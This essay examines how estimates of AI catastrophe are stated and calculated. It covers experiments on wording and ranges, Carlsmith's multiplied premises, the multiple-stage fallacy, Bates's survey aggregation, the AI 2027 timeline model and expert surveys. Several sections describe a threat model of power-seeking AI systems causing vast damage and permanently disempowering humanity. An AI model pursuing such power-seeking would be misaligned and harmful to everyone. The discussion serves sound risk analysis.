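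The closest evidence on labels comes from Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*. They showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how much eye protection reduces the spread of COVID-19. Some versions rated the quality of the evidence as "high" or "low", and one gave no rating. People who saw "low" trusted the information a quarter of a standard deviation less than people who saw no rating, and thought eye protection somewhat less effective. People who saw "high" responded much like people who saw no rating.

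So listeners seem to assume the evidence is good unless somebody warns them, and a warning has a modest effect. In the first of the two experiments, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.74 when the evidence was labelled "high" quality and 4.11, still slightly above the midpoint, when it was labelled "low".

Lina Khan's p(doom) may be an example of anchoring outside the laboratory. In 2023, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she put it at about 15% and presented this as optimistic. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament had given a much lower figure for extinction. Khan's figure sounds optimistic only next to the much higher ones that people in the AI industry were giving. Those may have anchored her, but one remark isn't enough to tell, because she may have meant a milder catastrophe than extinction.

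### Whether a percentage sounds like a measurement

The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments on how exact figures affect listeners, published in 2014 by the psychologists Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer. In one, volunteers read other people's answers to geography questions and judged someone who answered "20.85 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In the other, volunteers played a game like *The Price Is Right* with advice from an audience, and preferred advisers who suggested prices like $63 over those who suggested $60.

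This is good evidence that false precision can mislead. A researcher who put the risk from AI at 11.3% would probably seem surer than one who said 10%, even if they knew no more. But both groups of advisers gave numbers, so the experiments can't show that "10%" sounds more rigorous than "a serious chance". Most p(doom) figures are round, and Hubinger's "over 10%" only sets a lower limit, so their lack of precision should suggest little confidence. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists one exception, the 99.99% given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

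Wording also affects whether a probability sounds like a fact. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, asked 192 people to rate sentences about whether it would rain tomorrow, all of which used the figure 80%. A rating of 1 meant the sentence reflected the speaker's own opinion, and a 4 meant it reflected objective facts, computation or consensus.

| Start of the sentence | Average rating |
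|---|---|
| I'd say there is an 80% chance | 1.81 |
| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 |
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 |
| There is an 80% chance | 3.01 |
| It is 80% certain | 3.04 |
| There is an 80% probability | 3.12 |

So people don't assume that every percentage was calculated. They assume it much more after "there is" than after "I'd say", even for rain, where they know that forecasters use models. Valentine's argument is about experts, though, and the sentences in this experiment had no named speaker. "I think" may sound less like an opinion when the head of a research team says it.

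Speakers also have a reason to avoid the first person, since admitting that the uncertainty is their own may make them less credible. Løhre and Teigen's earlier experiments, which Fox and Ülkümen summarize, suggested that "I am 60% certain" tells listeners more about the speaker's views than "it is 60% certain" but seems less reliable. *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted* (Løhre and Teigen, 2020) reports a later study of 259 people, who judged leaders choosing between two projects. Participants preferred leaders who said "it is uncertain" which project was better to those who said "I am uncertain".

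### Ranges and caveats

A speaker who worries about misleading people could give a range, or just say that the number is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in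 the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a sentence saying the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.55. On the BBC site, a range made the unemployment rate seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust.

Van der Bles and colleagues find this reassuring, because statisticians can be open about uncertainty without losing their audience. That is good news for official statistics, but listeners should trust a guess less than an unemployment rate, and a range barely lowers their trust. The sentence worked better for guesses. It increased how uncertain the number seemed by about twice as much as a range did, and it reduced trust in the number's source only a little.

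Two smaller results matter for anyone stating a p(doom). Adding only the word "estimated" to a number did not change how uncertain people thought it was, and halving or doubling a range hardly changed their impression of the uncertainty. Dario Amodei has given a p(doom) of 10% to 25%, and Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, 5% to 50%. Listeners who don't know what range to expect may see little difference between the two.

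Adding a range to a number can even make it more persuasive. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people. In most of them, participants predicted the scores of upcoming games and could earn money for accuracy. They then saw a statistical model's prediction, such as that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Half of them also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always large enough to rule out chance. One possible reason is that people whose own guess falls outside the range start to doubt their guess.

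Those ranges came from past games and other data. A range around a hunch may be just as persuasive without any data behind it, and it will probably be too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman report that when people gave limits that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, the value fell outside them about 30% of the time. They attribute this partly to anchoring, in which people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it.

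None of these experiments used a probability based on someone's judgment alone. The LessWrong post *Paper summary the effects of communicating uncertainty* notes this limit in the work of van der Bles and colleagues. An unemployment rate has a true value that a better survey could find, so readers may treat it quite differently from a researcher's belief about the end of the world.

### What words cost

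Avoiding numbers has drawbacks too. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates told its readers there was a "serious possibility" that the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia that year. The Yale historian Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, took this to mean about 65%. When he asked the members of the board responsible for the estimates, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account quoted in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018). Unlike Kennedy's misreading of "a fair chance" ten years later, which was a reader's mistake, this was a disagreement among the people behind the report.

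Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, begins with an officer explaining aerial photographs of a new airfield. The officer says that it has a 10,000-foot runway, that it is "almost certainly" military, and that the enemy may extend it. Only the first statement is a measurement. The others are judgments, and Kent wanted analysts to express them with a few phrases, each with fixed odds. The CIA's introduction to the essay says that his efforts to quantify them "did not prevail". Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

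The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change adopted fixed definitions for its probability phrases, but readers still misunderstood them. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what the phrase meant, the average answer was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports that people in 25 samples, covering 24 countries and 17 languages, also read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended.

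This makes strong findings about climate change sound weak, but it could have the opposite effect for AI. If people also pull phrases for small probabilities toward 50%, a researcher who says "unlikely" to avoid stating 10% may leave listeners with a higher number in mind. The 2024 review *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication* notes that numbers can reduce overestimates of risk and that people often prefer to have them.

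Combining words and numbers helps somewhat. In the international study, one group saw only the panel's phrases and another saw them with the numbers in brackets, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)". Verma, Howgego and Padma report that 27% of the first group understood the panel's meaning correctly, compared with 40% of the second, so most people who saw the numbers still misunderstood the phrases. Budescu (2016) recommended putting a range beside every phrase and letting authors narrow it when the data allowed, so that one "likely" might mean 60% to 85% and another 65% to 75%. That suits a panel with data, but someone with only a hunch has no basis for narrowing the range.

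### The reaction to Hubinger's figure

Hubinger's post in September 2026 backed Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that Coxon's announcement drew more than 110 million views. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People outside the laboratories, Axios said, increasingly heard such warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment.

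People who heard an alarm understood Hubinger correctly, since he wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. But the Boeing comparison is misleading about the evidence. An aircraft company's head of safety would have test results and crash records, and passengers would be right to assume that the one in ten came from that data. Hubinger had no equivalent, so a listener who correctly judged how worried he was could still overestimate how much he knew.

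The figure also changed as other people repeated it. Hubinger had written "I personally think", the kind of wording that people in Fox and Ülkümen's study heard as opinion. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, wrote that Hubinger "confidently declared" the likelihood to be greater than 10%. Scribner weakened the claim, writing that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's words "within the next decade" but then gave the deadline as 2030. Applying the same 10% to about four years instead of ten makes the implied yearly risk roughly two and a half times as high.

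Wright also reports that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. He could hold both views at once, because "existential risk" usually covers more than extinction and the earlier figure didn't have the ten-year limit. But a reader who saw both numbers might think he had become much less worried.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026), a software engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objects to stating the number at all. He argues that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says "10%", most people without a technical background, including journalists, assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists in the COVID-19 debates could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold accepts that such probabilities can help people compare and update their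 own beliefs. He wants researchers to keep warning the public and explaining what could go wrong, but without the number.

The journalists were less credulous than Gold feared. Scribner told readers that there was no scientific way to determine the odds, and quoted Hinton telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Wright complained of hunches dressed up in "seemingly objective statistics", and Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". All three articles appeared within about a week of the post. None of these writers offers a survey of ordinary readers, so we can't tell from them what those readers assumed. We also can't tell how much of the alarm came from the 10% and how much from the words "AI could kill all humans", which are frightening without a number.

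Harford has a different complaint, that even an accurate forecast that everyone understands may not help with a decision. People also make forecasts to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether laptops and game consoles would supply it. He doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates is a good way to start discussing how to regulate AI or prevent a disaster. That is a fair criticism of stopping at the number, but someone can give a number and then explain how the disaster might happen.

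In November, Valentine described a typical argument over such numbers. An employee of an AI company says there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone. A critic accuses AI safety researchers of scaring people by pretending to have a scientific model. A rationalist replies that a probability is only a report of what the speaker believes. Valentine has some sympathy for the critic, because the public expects an expert's number to come from a procedure.

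The experiments partly support Valentine. Schneider and colleagues found that people treat unlabeled evidence as good evidence, though they tested this with a medical graphic. Fox and Ülkümen's results suggest that saying "I think" makes a number sound much less like the result of a calculation, at least when the subject is rain. Whether it does so when an AI researcher talks about extinction is still a matter of opinion, and so is how many people heard Hubinger's figure as a calculated one.

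### Stating a guess so that it misleads less

The table compares six ways of stating the same guess. The experiments covered topics other than AI, so the entries in the middle column are extrapolated from their results.

| Wording | Likely effect on listeners | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a 10% chance" | They hear something close to a fact | Hides that it is a guess |
| "I think there is a 10% chance" | They hear an opinion | Retellings can drop "I think" |
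| "Between 5% and 20%" | They trust it almost as much, and may follow it more | The limits are guesses too |
| "10%, but there are no good models for this" | They trust the number noticeably less | The second half gets lost in quotation |
| "A small but serious chance" | They disagree about what it means | Loses the estimate |
| "Unlikely (about 10%)" | More of them understand the size of the risk | Doesn't show where the number came from |

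Valentine suggests saying "a small but serious chance" to people who don't need much precision. Kent's colleagues read "serious possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%. The word "small" should rule out the top of that range, but listeners could still take Valentine's phrase to mean 2% or 30%.

Valentine also suggests quoting the median answer from a survey of researchers, with error bars. This is accurate, but it may make the original problem worse. A survey is an actual procedure, and its error bars look like those around an unemployment rate, but they describe what researchers believe, not how far those beliefs are from the truth. The speaker could also give no number and say only that the risk is far too high. Valentine admits that this conveys hardly anything, and a listener couldn't tell whether the speaker meant 1% or 50%.

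The first-person number with an explicit warning seems the best of these, provided that the warning is hard to cut. Valentine's version takes two sentences, and a reporter can quote the second one alone. A speaker could instead use one short sentence, such as "My guess, which isn't based on any model, is a 10% chance of extinction by 2036." Including the outcome and the year would have made Shendruk's slip less likely. Stating that the number isn't based on a model also matters, because readers couldn't tell from "estimated" alone whether it was. Some listeners would trust the speaker less for admitting this, and a journalist could still report that the speaker had "declared" a 10% risk.

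## Multiplying guesses about AI catastrophe

Some people who state a p(doom) also publish the calculation behind it, so that readers can see which guesses it depends on. The best-known is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder of work on AI risk. He split one route to catastrophe into six premises, guessed a probability for each and multiplied them.

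### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith worries about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans based on an accurate understanding of what they could gain from power over people. He argues that people might build such systems by 2070, fail to control what they aim for, and permanently lose power to them.

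Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true, so multiplying them is correct by the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). The last two columns show the effect of lowering or raising every guess by ten percentage points, with the final guess capped at 99%.

| Premise | Carlsmith's guess | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
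| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 99% |
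| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.5% |

Carlsmith gives a reason for each guess. He puts the incentives at only 80% because companies might get most of what they want from collections of specialized programs that don't plan. He puts the chance that unsafe systems are much easier to build at 40% because developers may be able to remove most of the dangerous behavior they can observe in training. He thinks humanity could suffer a trillion dollars of damage and still recover control, since that is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He admits he hasn't thought much about the 95%.

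Ten points is a small mistake for guesses like these, yet the totals in the last two columns differ by a factor of nearly eight. Those columns assume that all six guesses are wrong in the same direction. If the mistakes were independent, some would cancel, and the total would usually be between 3% and 7%. But one person's mistakes probably run in the same direction, since someone who overestimates how well governments will respond to accidents will set several of these numbers too low.

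Carlsmith tried his own low and high values and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, though he called that adjustment unprincipled. He had already tried to allow for the chance that the whole picture was wrong, so a reader who lowered the 5% for that reason would count the doubt twice.

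In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers can't argue with each part of the new estimate as they could with the original 5%. Raising the chance that humans permanently lose power from 40% to 80% would bring the total to 10.3%, but smaller increases in several premises would also bring it above 10%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

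In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, he listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. By Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Trump went on to win it.

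Yudkowsky uses this forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages leading to an event, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies them into a tiny number. He blames this partly on people's reluctance to give any stage a probability near 100%, and partly on their forgetting that the event might happen without every stage. They also tend to treat the stages as independent, when success at the early ones should raise the probability they give the later ones.

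Treating the stages as independent can change the answer a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Before the race, his chance of passing any one stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate passes all six with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, and a weak one almost never does, so the correct answer is about 27%. If he passed the first four stages, he would almost certainly be a strong candidate, with an 81% chance of passing the last two.

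Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory doesn't prove that Silver's method was wrong. Silver later accepted that the estimate had been far too low, as the computational physicist who writes as titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. But titotal thinks it was reasonable to split the race into stages. A long campaign makes things harder for outsiders, and a forecaster who ignored that would have overrated earlier candidates whose popularity faded, such as Herman Cain.

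Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method for a similar reason. Yudkowsky had also criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman replies that when people have little evidence, writing out the steps makes them think through each one and guards against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building his model he decided what probability would persuade him to sign up.

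*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, in which someone can make an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen. If they list ten routes to a disaster, give each a 10% chance, and treat them as independent, the chance of disaster comes to about 65%. Someone reluctant to call any route nearly impossible will therefore overstate the risk, just as someone reluctant to call any stage nearly certain will understate it.

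### Soares against Carlsmith

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from this fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies, Soares argues that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three.

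Carlsmith had also written a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. If the number of steps mattered as much as Soares feared, the shorter version should have produced a higher figure. But this is a weak test, because Carlsmith had tried to keep his numbers consistent between the versions. Giving three premises to one group of people and six to another would be more informative.

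Soares tested whether splitting the argument into more premises would lower his own estimate. He put 85%, 95% and 95% on the three premises, for a total of 77%, and predicted that six would give a lower total. He then put 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% on the six, for a total of 69%. The extra steps lowered his estimate by eight points, far too little to explain the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5%. Two premises account for much of that gap. Soares gave 90% to unsafe systems being much easier to build and 95% to the damage growing until humans lose power, while Carlsmith gave 40% to each.

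They could then argue about those premises. Soares thought that an AI able to cause a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone, so people would seldom get a warning first. He also expected them to waste any warning they got, as he thought they were doing with COVID-19. Carlsmith imagined an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, and expected this to lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. He pointed to how strongly societies had reacted to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But he had some sympathy for Soares's first point, and said he had been thinking about revising his 40% for the loss of power because it and trillion-dollar damage might go together more than he had allowed.

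Carlsmith also defended breaking arguments into steps. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will get hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. That prediction requires several unlikely things to happen, so multiplying their probabilities is the right response. He thinks the skill is choosing steps that people can be uncertain about separately. If one thing drives several steps, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, it should be its own premise.

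Soares wanted Carlsmith to try multiplying the conditions for survival as well. Suppose, for example, that humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions, since a less competent research community could still solve an easy problem. He is right, but a catastrophe might also happen even if some of his own premises are false. He answered that nearly every story about AI seizing power includes his premises, and he doubted that the exceptions made up more than half of the risk. Even if he is right about that, the true figure could be close to twice his total.

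Soares accepted that some arguments depend on several things being true, but he objected to how Carlsmith had split this one. The equation is always valid. Whether Carlsmith's conditional guesses are too low depends on the facts about AI, and counting the premises can't settle that.

A related problem is that readers who change one of Carlsmith's numbers, as he invites them to, may need to change others too. AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, so a reader might now raise the probability of the first premise to nearly 100%, which brings the total to 7.9%. But Soares said he would be much more hopeful if human-level AI came after 2070. If an early arrival leaves less time to make AI safe, the reader should also raise the probability of the third premise, which would increase the total further.

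Guessing the final answer directly is also a problem, because the answer can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In titotal's account of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, American college graduates gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100 when they answered in percentages. A follow-up survey of the same sample gave examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. This is a change by a factor of 600,000, compared with a factor of eight when every guess in Carlsmith's calculation moves ten points.

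### Ranges on every step

Alex Bates, a health economist, thought that single guesses like Carlsmith's hid how uncertain people were about each step. In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), he used the whole spread of people's answers and estimated the risk at about 1.6%. He entered the essay in a contest held by a charitable fund whose central estimate of the risk, given that human-level AI exists, was 15%.

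Bates asked 42 readers of rationalist and effective altruist websites to estimate the probability of steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming people build human-level AI. A computer then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 3% in about half the runs and 50% or more in about one in twenty.

Bates explained the low result by saying that a single low answer makes the result of a whole run low. If the first few steps have brought the risk down to 1%, a later step at 100% can't bring it back up. This is true of any one run, but it doesn't lower the average across all of them. Suppose there are two steps, and for each, half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. The four possible combinations are equally likely and give 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, the same as the product of the two 50% averages.

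The same holds for any number of independent steps. If X and Y are independent, each possible value of X is paired with the full range of Y, so on average it gets multiplied by the mean of Y. Therefore

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

where E means the average over all possibilities. Putting a wide range around a guess makes the results more spread out, but their mean stays the same as long as the mean of each step does.

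Bates's survey shows this too. He got very different answers by combining the same responses in different ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Take the ordinary mean for each question, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Multiply in each random run, then take the ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply in each random run, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
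| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the ordinary mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The ordinary mean is almost the same whether Bates averages before or after multiplying, as the equation predicts. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% appears only with the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, he converts each probability *p* into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), takes their geometric mean, and converts the result back into a probability. This mean gives a lot of weight to very small probabilities. In the two-step example, it is 12.5% instead of 25%.

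Commenters argued that the geometric mean is the wrong average to use for decisions. In one commenter's example, you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with each equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. If the bet pays $80 when you win and costs $20 when you lose, you gain $5 on average by taking it. The geometric mean of odds gives a 9% chance of winning, so anyone who used it would wrongly turn the bet down.

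Another commenter found a contradiction in Bates's results. Bates reported a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the total chance of catastrophe, which is more than his headline figure.

The geometric mean of odds has a good record for pooling people's forecasts of the same event. That is a reason to use it on the respondents' own totals, where it gives 2.3%, but not on random combinations of answers that no respondent gave. Even then, a few very low answers can have a large effect. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric result from the random runs rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

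Mixing different people's answers also assumes that the steps are independent. One commenter imagined two people, Aida and Bjorn, who each answer six questions. Aida says 10% every time and Bjorn says 99%, so multiplying their answers gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn. Someone who trusts them equally should put the risk at about 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly every run includes several of Aida's low numbers. Bates's respondents were much less consistently high or low than this, but keeping each person's answers together still raised the ordinary mean from 9.65% to 17.3%. He acknowledged that his method handles related steps badly, and thought this might have roughly halved his result.

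Bates also concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. His survey can't support that, because it measured how much people disagree, not how the risk varies between possible worlds. As another commenter pointed out, a person who thinks a fair coin will decide our fate would answer 50%, and so would a person who thinks the risk is either 1% or 99% but can't tell which.

Still, Bates is right that an average can hide useful information. He compares it to buying a house in a neighborhood where one bad electrician wired some of the homes. The average risk of fire might be 10% a year, but it is 50% in the homes he wired and 1% in the rest. A buyer who knows this should find out who did the wiring before buying insurance. Bates wanted funders to take a similar approach to AI by studying whether people could contain a system that tried to seize power, since the answers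 to that question best separated his low-risk runs from his high-risk ones.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

A guess is harder to spot in a computer model that also uses real data. *AI 2027*, a scenario that predicted extremely fast AI progress, came with a simulation of when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human. The simulation forecasts a date and does not estimate the chance of catastrophe. None of the authors had 2027 as their median forecast, but they presented it as a plausible year and supported it with code and graphs.

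titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code. One of its two methods starts with measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI on tasks and records how long those tasks take people. In early 2025, AI could complete tasks of about 15 minutes with 80% reliability. The model assumes that this length will double in the next four and a half months. After that, the authors give roughly 40% to a steady rate of doubling and roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

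On the accelerating curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length in less than four years. The table compares the two curves, counting 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out the speedup that the model adds for AI helping with research.

| Length of task AI can do | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
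|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of human work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of human work | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinitely long | Never | 45 months |

Two of the forecasters chose the first two lengths as their thresholds for a superhuman coder. On the steady curve, choosing ten years instead of six weeks delays the date by more than two years. On the accelerating curve it adds only about eight months, so the forecasters' large disagreement about the threshold has little effect on the date. When a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival in the full simulation was still 2026.

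The 10% is a made-up number, and titotal found no explanation for it. The curve would reach infinity after 90 months if the number were 5%, and after 30 months if it were 15%. The original simulation varied many other inputs to show uncertainty but kept this one fixed, so the range of dates on its graphs was narrower than it should have been.

The authors did give reasons for expecting some acceleration. They thought people need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, which learns from examples and has far fewer examples of long projects. The authors also noted that companies had started releasing models sooner after training them. But if older models were ready long before their release, progress has been slower than the release dates suggest, which is a reason to expect less acceleration. Eli Lifland,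 one of the authors, agreed to remove the argument.

Lifland released a revised model that treated the 10% as uncertain on June 8, 2025, eleven days before the critique appeared. He checked a draft of the critique for factual errors and promised several more changes to the description of the model, though he still disagreed about the method. titotal thought that the revised model was better but that most of the objections still applied.

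The authors answered that their model was imperfect but the least bad one available, and that publishing it had allowed people like titotal to criticize it. Some readers thought the critique went too far. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demanded too close a match with past data in several places. That is a fair point about forecasting in general, because a model that fits the past perfectly can still miss a change in the trend. It is a weaker defense of this curve, since past data could hardly distinguish it from steady doubling. After one year, steady doubling predicts about sixfold growth in task lengths and this curve predicts about eightfold, but after three years they predict 256-fold and nearly 40,000-fold growth.

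The critique's main complaint was that people base life decisions on "shoddy toy models". Others asked what those people should use instead, since everyone has to plan around some expectation about AI. People could treat the model as one rough guess among several and avoid any plan that works only if its date is right. But they would need to know how rough the model is, and that was hard to tell from the graphs. *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response to titotal, describes looking through the simulation code and setting the chance of the accelerating curve to about zero because it seemed suspicious, but its author hadn't noticed how strangely the curve behaved until reading the critique.

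## AI catastrophe estimates and their use in policy

An official who looks up the probability of an AI catastrophe can find estimates from well-informed people that differ more than a hundredfold. Some of that spread is real disagreement, and the rest arises because the questions differed in outcome, deadline and wording.

### The tournament's extinction estimates

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and experts argued for months and could earn money by persuading others. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that a quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and another quarter gave 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

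The typical AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did. The AI experts disagreed even more with one another, with the top quarter's estimates at least 48 times the bottom quarter's. The two groups also overlapped. For example, a superforecaster who said 1% gave a higher estimate than at least a quarter of the AI experts.

The organizers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Lack of effort may be part of the reason. One participant later complained online that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right.

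For a smaller follow-up in 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" group put it at 0.12%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, and that the definition of catastrophe covered some declines in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The average of the two groups' estimates is about 10%, which neither group believed. An official who saw only that average would think the experts were moderately worried and would miss how sharply they disagreed.

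### How the question changes the answer

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading conferences and journals. Each person saw one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

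| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question received higher answers than the first, but it should have received lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to this outcome. The gap between the means is too large to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

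The format of the question also affected the answers. The survey asked people to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among several possible results, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. That last category should contain everything in the three questions above, yet its mean was only 9%. People apparently give a disaster less probability when they have to take it away from other outcomes. The medians don't show this difference, because the median for the extremely bad category was also 5%.

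Wording changed the forecasts of AI progress even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to justify.

Only 15% of the people invited took part in the survey, and critics including Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that worried researchers were more likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence against the claim that worried researchers inflated the result, but it also makes the meaning of the 5% less clear, since people who had barely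 considered the subject gave the same median as respondents overall.

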